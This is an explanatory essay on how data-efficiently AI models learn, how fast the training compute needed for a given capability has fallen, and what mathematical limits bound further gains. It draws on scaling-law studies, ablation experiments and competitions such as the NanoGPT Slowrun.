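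Language models can learn quickly from information in the prompt. After training, a model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly once the prompt includes its documentation. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *The sample efficiency black hole* (crescit_eundo, 2026) argues that learning from the prompt is the fair equivalent of human learning, and that it works with a few examples or even one.

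Patel replies that even a trained model needs a lot of data to learn a new skill. Developers hire specialists to produce examples of tasks as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files, and he estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and training reinforces the successful attempts, it may try each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student tries a textbook problem once or twice. Patel doesn't cite a controlled comparison between models and students, and the model may end up more reliable than the student.

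Both observations can be correct, because they concern different amounts of learning. A model that picks up a notation from its prompt is mostly recombining what it learned in training, and it loses the notation when the conversation ends. Becoming a competent accountant requires thousands of connected habits that have to last. People can do both with little data, but current models can do only the first.

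### Training at the scale of a childhood

The BabyLM challenge tests what better methods can achieve with only as many words as a child hears. Participants compete to train the best language model on at most 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues drew their recommendations from more than 30 submissions. One popular idea, ordering the text from simple to difficult, brought little improvement. This counts against the theory that children learn quickly because adults give them a well-chosen curriculum.

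Raviv and colleagues had more success with an easier problem. They trained a program, starting from random parameters, on recordings of the speech one child heard, in the original order. One part learned to divide the sound into short units, and a second part learned to predict the next unit. When the program could reliably predict a sequence, it stored that sequence in a dictionary. It learned thousands of words this way, and its vocabulary grew at about the same pace as the child's.

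After each day's speech, the program had to rehearse a sample from earlier days, much as the brain is thought to replay memories during sleep. But the team had replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech, and it accounted for differences between children by adjusting the amount of rehearsal and two other settings. The study, a preprint, shows that an infant's experience contains enough information to find the words in speech. The program did not learn what any of the words mean, however, and was still a long way from holding a conversation.

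### Buying data efficiency with compute

Developers have had little reason to use text sparingly because more was always available. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what they could do if text were scarce and compute unlimited. They trained their networks on 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be Patel's figure for a human childhood and youth.

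The usual methods soon stopped helping. When Kim and colleagues made many passes over the text or enlarged the network, it began to memorize the text and its predictions on new text got worse. The best loss with standard settings was 3.75 nats. Their first remedy was regularization, which is any technique that discourages memorization. They used weight decay, which keeps parameters small, and found that their largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, predictions kept improving as the networks grew.

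The second remedy was ensembling, which means training several networks on the same text, with different random starting values and orderings, and averaging their predictions. This helps because a passage often contains several clues to the next word. A single network tends to rely on one of them, and another network may rely on a different one. Together, three networks of 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single network of any size.

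| Method | Data saving, networks actually trained | Data saving, extrapolated to unlimited size | Extrapolated loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.1 times | 2.3 times | 3.43 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 times | 5.2 times | 3.17 |

The often-quoted 5.17-fold saving in data is an extrapolation. An ensemble of five networks, each with 1.4 billion parameters, achieved a 3.75-fold saving. The savings were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens of text, but nobody has tested them anywhere near the scale of frontier models.

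By the re-fitted Chinchilla law, no network, however large, could get below 3.73 nats with 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues used different text, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but their predicted limit of 3.17 nats suggests that the floor depends on the training method and can be lowered. Reaching human efficiency would require much larger gains. Multiplying the two savings, 7.1 and 5.17, gives about 37, which probably counts some of the gain twice because the experiment's baseline already used networks far larger than the Chinchilla proportions. Even a 37-fold saving would only reduce a 100,000-fold gap to about 2,700-fold.

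Running an ensemble takes as much compute as running all its members, but distillation can avoid most of that compute. A single network the same size as one member, trained on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. This method could even improve on a single network, by training a fresh copy on text the first one generated.

Kim and colleagues report a larger gain in data efficiency, 17.5-fold, for additional training in mathematics. They started with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight models trained on this sample averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the whole collection. The comparison favors the ensemble, because the single model used the original settings. On the small sample, smaller batches alone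 raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%, so better settings might have helped the larger run too. All the models had also been trained on an enormous amount of text beforehand.

The NanoGPT Slowrun, an open competition, has pushed the same approach further. Participants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited time, and the lowest loss on new text wins. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, using a tenth of the data. Later work in the same setting raised the data efficiency gain to about 13-fold by training each new network partly on the predictions of the one before. By the 6ND rule, a single pass of 18 billion parameters over 100 million tokens takes 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. Training a network with Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to tokens on a billion tokens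 would take only 3 × 10^17 FLOP, about 36 times less. The actual gap is larger because the ensembles make many passes over the data.

Game-playing programs can also use more computation to make up for having less data. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, learns a model of how a game responds to its actions and uses that model to plan ahead. It also reanalyzes old experience as it improves. With about two hours of play per game, it beat the human baseline on 15 of 26 Atari games, although it did very badly on some that require long exploration. Byrnes objects that imagined and replayed experience should count as experience when comparing programs with people, who don't learn from their surroundings while lost in thought. The distinction doesn't matter to a developer short of data, but it matters a lot when estimating how much compute software could save, because each imagined game takes computation.

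A few methods save both data and compute. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns, each generated by a hidden rule that the model had to infer. Training on ordinary text was then 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Gains of this size are useful, but they are much smaller than the gap between how much data models and people need.

### When poor sample efficiency matters

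Models can be commercially successful while learning thousands of times less efficiently than people because a developer only has to train a model once. A person who had to read every public code repository before writing a decent program would never be worth training, but Patel expects a model's training cost to be spread over billions of sessions. If expert examples for one skill cost $50 million, a billion uses would bring that down to 5 cents per use, far less than a professional charges.

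Spending the same $50 million on a procedure that one firm uses 10,000 times wouldn't make sense, because it would come to $5,000 per use. Poor sample efficiency therefore matters most for rare work, conditions that change before anyone can collect examples, and research problems where the examples don't exist yet. Patel suspects that even software engineering involves many problems unlike anything in the training data. How much of the economy consists of such work depends more on the nature of jobs than on neural networks.

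A shortage of data may also limit general training. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that compute for pre-training grows fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Under the Chinchilla proportions, four times the compute requires twice the text, so demand for text relative to supply would rise by a factor of 1.94 every year. A fivefold gain in data efficiency would offset two and a half years of that growth, and a tenfold gain three and a half, if developers could spare the extra compute these methods use.

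## How far training compute requirements have fallen, and why

Better network designs and more efficient use of data both lower the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. By most estimates, this requirement falls several-fold a year, but the central figures range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. Researchers also disagree about whether the savings come from a steady flow of new algorithms, from better training text, or from a few old innovations that save more as developers use more compute.

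### Two ways of estimating the yearly rate

The first method tracks the least training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. An analyst picks a narrow band of scores and plots the training compute of the models within it against their release dates. The slope of the line through the models that used the least compute gives the rate of decline. If one model took 10^24 FLOP and another matched it two years later with 10^23, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

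This method needs few assumptions, but any one band contains only a handful of models, and developers often don't publish their training compute. Accidents of timing can therefore produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that this implies an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, a year.

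The second method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and replaced the numbers of parameters and tokens with effective numbers that grow over time:

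N_eff = N · e^(g_N · t), D_eff = D · e^(g_D · t).

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better software increases the effectiveness of each parameter and each token. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. The fitted rates are those that best explain why newer models have lower loss than their size and data alone would predict.

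In the team's preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold gain per year, usually rounded to three. Extended from 2014 to 2023, this trend implies that better software was worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. The compute that developers actually used grew about a millionfold over the same period. The team warns that its data don't directly show a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold.

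Loss on old text collections is a narrow measure, but most newer tests become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing model capabilities and test difficulty on one scale. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test by using other models' results to link the tests.

Aaron Scher's 2025 analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, used the least-compute method. Parker Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also published a statistical estimate that year. Most of the figures below are listed in Ho's essay, but the figure of 60 comes from the title of Scher's analysis.

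| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly statistical model | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | Statistical model | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| The same paper, simple regression | Statistical model | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| The same paper, direct observation | Least compute | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
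| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | Least compute | 16 to 60 times; overall guess 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Scher's and Anson Ho's are 80% intervals around a personal judgement, while most of the others are 95% intervals or the spread between groups of models. The range for the 2024 paper is wider than the one it published, because a later calculation used updated data. The Rosetta Stone paper's central estimate varies from 6 to 20 depending on the choice of method alone.

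The estimates mostly concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, has recently brought some of the largest improvements, but too little data on its compute is public to fit a trend. Anson Ho's guess of tenfold is meant to include post-training.

A comparison at equal compute suggests that fast progress is not just a statistical artifact. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU. Ho uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in the GPT series to calculate a two- to fivefold gain in compute efficiency per year. Tuning to well-known tests may inflate this figure, as with the densing law.

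### Laboratories choose their compute

Statistical estimates have a more basic problem. The 2024 model assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that software quality differs between laboratories, and each chooses how much compute and data to use after seeing how well its methods work.

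His argument is easiest to follow if data is the only thing that limits performance. The loss then obeys

ln L = constant − b · ln D − s · t − b · ε,

where b is the benefit of more data, s is the yearly improvement from better software, and ε is how much better a laboratory's methods are than the average for that year. The rate of software progress is s/b. An analyst can see D and t but not ε. If laboratories with good methods need less data to compete, they will tend to use less, and data will look less useful than it is. The estimate of b will be too low and the estimate of s/b too high. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the error runs the other way.

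Experiments that keep the software fixed give b a value of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 fit puts it near 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap means the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would reduce it from threefold a year to 13% a year. Whitfill describes the figure as a first pass, because the two values of b could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the low value to the scale of the models in their dataset.

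He also simulated the bias with the real dataset sizes and dates. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between good methods and large datasets produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which nobody outside them knows. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 paper, concedes that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". To remove the bias, researchers have to run experiments in which they choose the software and the compute themselves, because collecting more models of the same kind would not remove it.

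### Switching off one innovation at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran such experiments at MIT for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, reversed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

Most of the innovations saved little compute. Adam, now the standard optimiser, and rescaling a layer's inputs instead of its outputs each came close to halving the compute needed. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed the result by less than 5%.

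The gains also overlapped. Reversing four changes separately suggested that together they cut compute 3.4-fold, but a transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine performs worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it, so the test exaggerates how much engines have improved. Developers who multiply the gains claimed in separate papers will overestimate the total saving for the same reason.

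Together, these innovations produced less than a tenfold gain. The team estimated from the literature that others it hadn't tested would add less than another tenfold. That makes the total gain less than 100-fold, compared with the statistical estimate of 22,000-fold.

### Innovations that save more at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training networks of different sizes. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The networks had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

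The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The difference in efficiency between the modern transformer and the version with four innovations removed hardly changed with scale.

The transformer's advantage grows with scale because its loss falls faster as training compute, C, increases. In the team's fits, the loss above a floor of 1.9 nats falls as 1/C^0.067 for the LSTM and as 1/C^0.093 for the transformer. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger.

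The second scale-dependent innovation was the move to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and training tokens. Developers had previously followed a 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues, which increased parameters as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the loss under both rules. They found that the rules perform about equally well near 10^20 FLOP, but by 2 × 10^23 FLOP the older one wastes nearly nine-tenths of the compute.

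The total gain over the LSTM is 21,400-fold when extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the team takes as the compute frontier of 2025. Switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 846, and Chinchilla's rebalancing for a factor of nearly 10. Together they make up 91% of the progress, counted in orders of magnitude (3.9 out of 4.3). The same method gives a total gain of 6,930-fold for 2023, about a third of the 22,000-fold from the statistical estimate. Better data, better tokenisers or a long tail of small innovations could account for the rest.

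If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries was the growing benefit of two existing innovations. The measured rate of progress then depends on which architecture is the baseline. In one of the team's calculations, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over a dense transformer, and so shows no yearly progress against it.

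### How fragile the extrapolation is

The largest gains are at scales far beyond those tested in the experiments. Compute increases by almost seven orders of magnitude from 3 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and a gain that grows as C^0.39 increases about 440-fold over that range. Multiplying this by the measured 26-fold gain, and by 2 for mixtures of experts, gives 23,000, close to the published total. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, the same calculation would give about 9,000.

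Even the 26-fold figure may depend partly on a fitted curve. At that ratio, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 3 × 10^16, but according to Ho's essay, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17.

A revised version of the paper gives 3,360 as its central figure for 2023, less than half the earlier 6,930. Its sensitivity analysis varies the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. If the curves keep their measured values at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. If only the exponent in the formula changes, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is fairer, because the wider one includes curves that contradict the measurements, but even the narrower range spans nearly two orders of magnitude.

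The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Turning off dropout, which the best earlier LSTMs had used, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 nats. Further tuning at each size could narrow the gap or change the slope. Earlier studies disagree about whether architecture affects the slope. One found that transformers improve faster than LSTMs on speech, while others found little difference between designs.

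The estimated gain from Chinchilla's rebalancing depends on constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With their re-fitted constants, the same calculation at 2 × 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of about 5 instead of nearly 10, which by itself would halve the total.

Other evidence suggests that the paper understates the role of scale. It puts the gain from mixtures of experts at a fixed twofold, whereas experiments by Tian and colleagues found a gain of about sevenfold that was still growing with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites another study that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The claim that some important innovations save more compute at larger scale therefore looks fairly secure, but totals such as 21,400 do not. They are also unlikely to be checked directly, since that would require training an LSTM with 10^23 FLOP.

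### Better data

A rival explanation, which Beren Millidge gives in *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, is that most of what analysts call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Analysts usually apply that label to any improvement that growth in compute cannot explain, which Millidge argues is misleading. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter them heavily, adjust the mixture of sources, and add synthetic text written by other models for the tasks they care about. They also spend billions of dollars on data. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training examples, has reported revenue of over $1 billion.

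Better data could explain a puzzle that Anson Ho raises. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 roughly a million times as efficient, but their designs don't look different enough to account for that. Better data also explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do why capabilities kept improving during a recent year in which training compute grew little.

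The statistical estimates can't separate the effect of better text from the effect of algorithms that learn more from each token, because both appear in the 2024 model as growth in effective data.

An experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of training recipes and data. The team trained small models on combinations of representative recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The first collection was OpenWebText, some 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last was UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select text that improves models.

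The score was an average over ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, or 1.51-fold a year, and the newest recipe improved it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year.

Multiplying the separate gains overstates the total here too. If the two savings were independent, together they would give 12 × 3.7, or 44-fold. The team measured 1.57-fold a year for the newest recipe and data together, or only about 15-fold over six years. The team still describes the gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. These results can both hold if scores rise more slowly at higher compute, or if the remaining interactions are important.

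This experiment is consistent with the case for scale-dependent algorithms, because it left out the two innovations that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and the team chose the best model size for every compute budget, so no run was held back by Kaplan's proportions. The experiment therefore compared the contribution of data with that of the remaining algorithmic progress. At 10^19 FLOP, it also couldn't detect innovations that only help much larger models. The team argues that many recipe changes mainly kept large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't appear as a compute saving in a small run.

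Filtering may matter less at larger scale. A small network has to use its limited capacity on the best text, but a large one has room for mediocre text too. Filtering also leaves less text, and repeating a small set many times eventually works worse than using a larger, lower-quality one. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until no filtering is best. Most of the collections in the 2019–2025 experiment were selected from the same web archive, so the gains from better selection are finite. Synthetic text could extend those gains, but the experiment didn't test it.

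### Counting the teacher's compute

When a small model is distilled from a larger one or trained on synthetic text from it, estimates of the small model's training compute usually leave out the larger model's compute, as with DistilBERT.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of text, which takes another 2 × 10^23 FLOP at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A student with 8 billion parameters trains on that text, using 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. If the student matches the teacher on some test, an analyst who counts only the student's training will report a 125-fold gain in efficiency. But generating the text takes about four times as much compute as training the student, and all three steps together take slightly more than training the teacher alone.

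The correct count depends on the question. For a company that already owns the teacher, or for someone who can copy its outputs, the student does take little compute to train. If the teacher serves 100 students, each one's share of the teacher's training is only 6 × 10^22 FLOP. But the full chain has to be counted when the question is what a fixed amount of compute can achieve without a better model to learn from. The least-compute method is especially prone to leaving out the teacher's compute, because it selects the model that took the least compute to train at each level, and those models are often distilled.

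The error can't explain all of the measured progress. Some of the studies in the table still found rapid gains after trying to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic text. It's hard to judge how many such models remained, because many developers don't say what they trained on.

### Faster code

Some competitions measure training efficiency on a fixed task. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a counterpart to the Slowrun, participants train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under 3 minutes about a year later, a more than 15-fold speedup.

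In a related test, Anthropic gives its own models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. Its models achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026.

Neither result translates directly into a yearly rate of software progress, because running time depends on two things:

time = operations needed / operations performed per second.

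A better learning algorithm reduces the number of operations needed for training. Better code increases the number of operations the chip performs per second, by keeping the chip busy, moving less data or using lower-precision arithmetic. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention faster without reducing the number of operations. If better code raises a program from 10% to 50% of a chip's peak speed, training takes a fifth of the time, but the network learns no more from each operation. Further improvements to the code could then at most double the speed at the same precision.

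Participants in the speedrun found a better optimiser, which reduces the training needed, but they also tuned their code to one type of chip. Gains on a model this small may not carry over to larger ones. Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

The starting program stayed the same, so the rise from 3 to 52 on Anthropic's task mainly measures how much better the models became at programming. The size of the possible speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is. A frontier developer's training code has already had years of expert tuning, so the same model would speed it up much less. The result is better evidence of how much AI can help with research than of how efficient networks can become.

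### Past gains and the remaining room

Many past savings came from changes that developers can make only once, such as switching from LSTMs to transformers or adopting Chinchilla's ratio of training data to parameters. The measured benefit of these changes over the old methods will keep growing as compute grows, even if researchers discover nothing new.

Holding compute fixed removes much of this effect. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that software progress between 2017 and 2025 raised training efficiency 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold along the path of rising compute, or 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM. Without that step, Gundlach and colleagues' other estimates imply roughly a two- to threefold gain over the eight years, excluding better data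 and post-training. The fixed-compute figures are more relevant to forecasts in which AI systems improve software while hardware stays the same.

The trend also doesn't show where it will end. If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year until it nears a ceiling, the record up to that point looks the same whether two orders of magnitude remain or twelve. A slowdown might give some warning, but the data are too noisy to reveal a mild one. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a change of pace in their dataset, and noted that their test could easily miss a small one.

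Scale-dependence can support a high estimate of the remaining room for improvement as well as a low one. Forethought suggests that different methods may become useful at each level of compute. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is a plausible example. It can only reinforce successes, so it would have done little for a model like GPT-2, which almost never solved the problems. Someone who had studied only models of that size couldn't have included it in a forecast. A similar method may become useful at 10^28 FLOP, but researchers can't tell from work at today's scale whether it exists or how much compute it would save.

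## What mathematics and older algorithms say about limits

Some mathematical limits apply to every learning method. Text is partly unpredictable, some facts don't follow from any others, and some problems take a minimum amount of computation. Older fields of computing show how such limits work in practice.

### The unpredictability of text

Even an ideal predictor can't know whether "She ordered a" continues with "coffee" or "taxi". Hoffmann and colleagues equate E, the floor in the Chinchilla law, with this unpredictability, the entropy of natural text. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, their published constants give

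L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats.

At the floor of 1.69, the model would be guessing among 5.4 equally likely tokens instead of about 7. If the floor is right, no improvement in software or hardware could lower the loss on this text by more than 0.25 nats. The constants re-fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues give a loss of 1.97 and a floor of 1.82, a gap of only 0.16 nats. Their standard error on the floor is 0.03, so the fit is compatible with a gap anywhere from 0.10 to 0.22 nats.

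Nobody has measured the floor, the level at which the fitted curve would flatten out with unlimited parameters and text. Estimates of it depend on the formula used for the curve, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several rival formulas. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of large models poorly, and that its errors grow with the difference in compute between those models and the ones used to fit it. Estimating the floor requires extrapolating further than predicting the loss of any actual model.

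How predictable text is also depends on how much earlier text the predictor can use. In the 1950s, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English passages and concluded that extra context stopped helping after about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) repeated the measurement with language models and found that, for many texts, uncertainty about the next character keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters.

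A small difference in loss can come with a large difference in ability. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's loss was only 0.08 nats lower than Gopher's, yet it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla may have been trained on some of those articles, which would make the true difference in loss even smaller. Loss can understate differences in ability because it weights every token equally, and most tokens involve choices of wording that hardly matter. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a difficult calculation, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. This lowers the loss on that token by 4.5 nats but the average loss by only 0.0045 nats, about 3% of the remaining gap under the re-fitted law.

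Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, so the floor doesn't limit a model's ability either. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A model has to solve the crime to predict the culprit's name in a detective story, whereas the author could choose the culprit first and invent the clues afterwards.

### Facts that follow from nothing else

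A short program can compute a million digits of π, so a learner doesn't need to store them. Random digits can't be shortened this way, because there are too few short programs for all the possible strings. At most one in 2^c bit strings of a given length has a description c bits shorter than the string. For c = 20, that is about one in a million.

A random ten-digit telephone number contains 33 bits of information, so a billion of them take up at least 33 billion bits, or about 4 gigabytes. A network would need 17 billion parameters to store them at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. A model with access to a directory could do without those parameters, but the directory would still take up 4 gigabytes.

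For isolated facts, this floor leaves far more room to save training compute than to save memory. In principle, a learner can store a number after seeing it once, and writing it into a table takes almost no arithmetic. But Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed about 1,000 presentations of each fact to reach their full capacity.

### Problems with a minimum cost

Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but no known method recovers them from their product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers use the term "one-way function" for a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, though nobody has proved that they exist. If they do, a short program can generate data that looks like noise to any learner with a realistic amount of compute.

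Finzi and colleagues showed how such compute requirements affect a neural network. They used a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each on or off, that change at every step based on their own state and their two neighbours'. The network had to predict the state of a 32-cell row after four steps of Rule 30, with some of the starting cells hidden. The compute it needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it were testing every combination. At that rate, hiding ten more cells would multiply the compute needed by about a thousand.

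Memory limits can also raise the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose each example is a random string of n bits, and its label records whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd. Slightly more than n examples are enough to find the set, but the usual method stores about n² bits. Finzi and colleagues cite a proof by Ran Raz that a learner with substantially less memory than that needs exponentially many examples.

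None of these results gives a minimum amount of compute for learning language or science. They mostly concern artificial problems that people can't solve either, and a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in typical cases.

### The structure a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much there is to learn in a dataset for a learner with limited compute. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the program P that minimizes

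length of P + expected value of log2(1/P(data)),

both in bits. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, the structure that the learner can extract. The second term is what still looks random to it. A larger time limit may turn apparent randomness into structure, so some of the Chinchilla floor could be regularity that today's networks can't afford to find.

Language models trained on three cellular automaton rules learned different amounts. With Rule 15, the loss quickly fell to its minimum because there was little to learn. With Rule 30, the loss didn't fall at all. With Rule 54, it kept falling slowly as the network learned more patterns, and epiplexity was high.

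For data that follow the Chinchilla law, the paper estimates the structure available with unlimited compute from the area between the loss curve and its final value:

structure = b/(1 − b) · B · D^(1 − b) nats.

With the re-fitted constants, the estimate for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens is about 6 × 10^10 nats, or 88 billion bits (11 gigabytes), which is only about 2% of the information in the text. The published constants give 128 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, 88 billion bits would fill a network of 44 billion parameters, not much smaller than Chinchilla. This type of estimate is usually several times higher than one from the paper's stricter method, and a different kind of learner might find a shorter description. Even so, like the storage experiments, it suggests that memory use could not be reduced by anything close to a factor of a million.

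Computation can sometimes replace stored structure. Given enough compute, a looped network learned to apply Rule 54 step by step, and the length of its program dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare with natural data. A simulation of physics might in principle explain all human writing, but running it would take far too much compute.

### Where scaling exponents come from

The hard limits leave a lot of room for improvement, so the practical question is how fast a better method could approach them. A method that changes only the constants A and B saves roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives the example of Muon, a newer optimiser that is about 40% more compute-efficient than the usual one across scales. A method that raises the exponents a and b is a scale-dependent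 innovation, meaning that the proportion it saves changes with scale.

Some theories derive the exponents from properties of language. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does so from measurements of how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. A simplified argument shows how these two rates could determine an exponent. Suppose the correlation at distance n falls as 1/n^p. A learner with D tokens can detect it only while it exceeds the sampling noise, about 1/√D, and so only up to a distance of roughly D^(1/2p). If the uncertainty that still longer context could remove falls as 1/n^q, the avoidable loss falls as 1/D^(q/2p). The paper's own formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the measured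 curves of two kinds of transformer on simple stories and on Wikipedia text.

Other theories derive the exponents from the network. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. They argue that loss also falls in inverse proportion to width, because of superposition, and to depth, because of averaging across layers. If they are right, all current language models share the same exponents, and near-term gains have to come from the constants. When a model sees each token once, training time grows with the amount of text, so the exponent for data should also be about one-third. The re-fitted Chinchilla value, 0.366 ± 0.02, is fairly close, but one rough match can't decide between the two explanations. The difference matters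 because a new design could avoid a bottleneck in the network but could not change the statistics of language.

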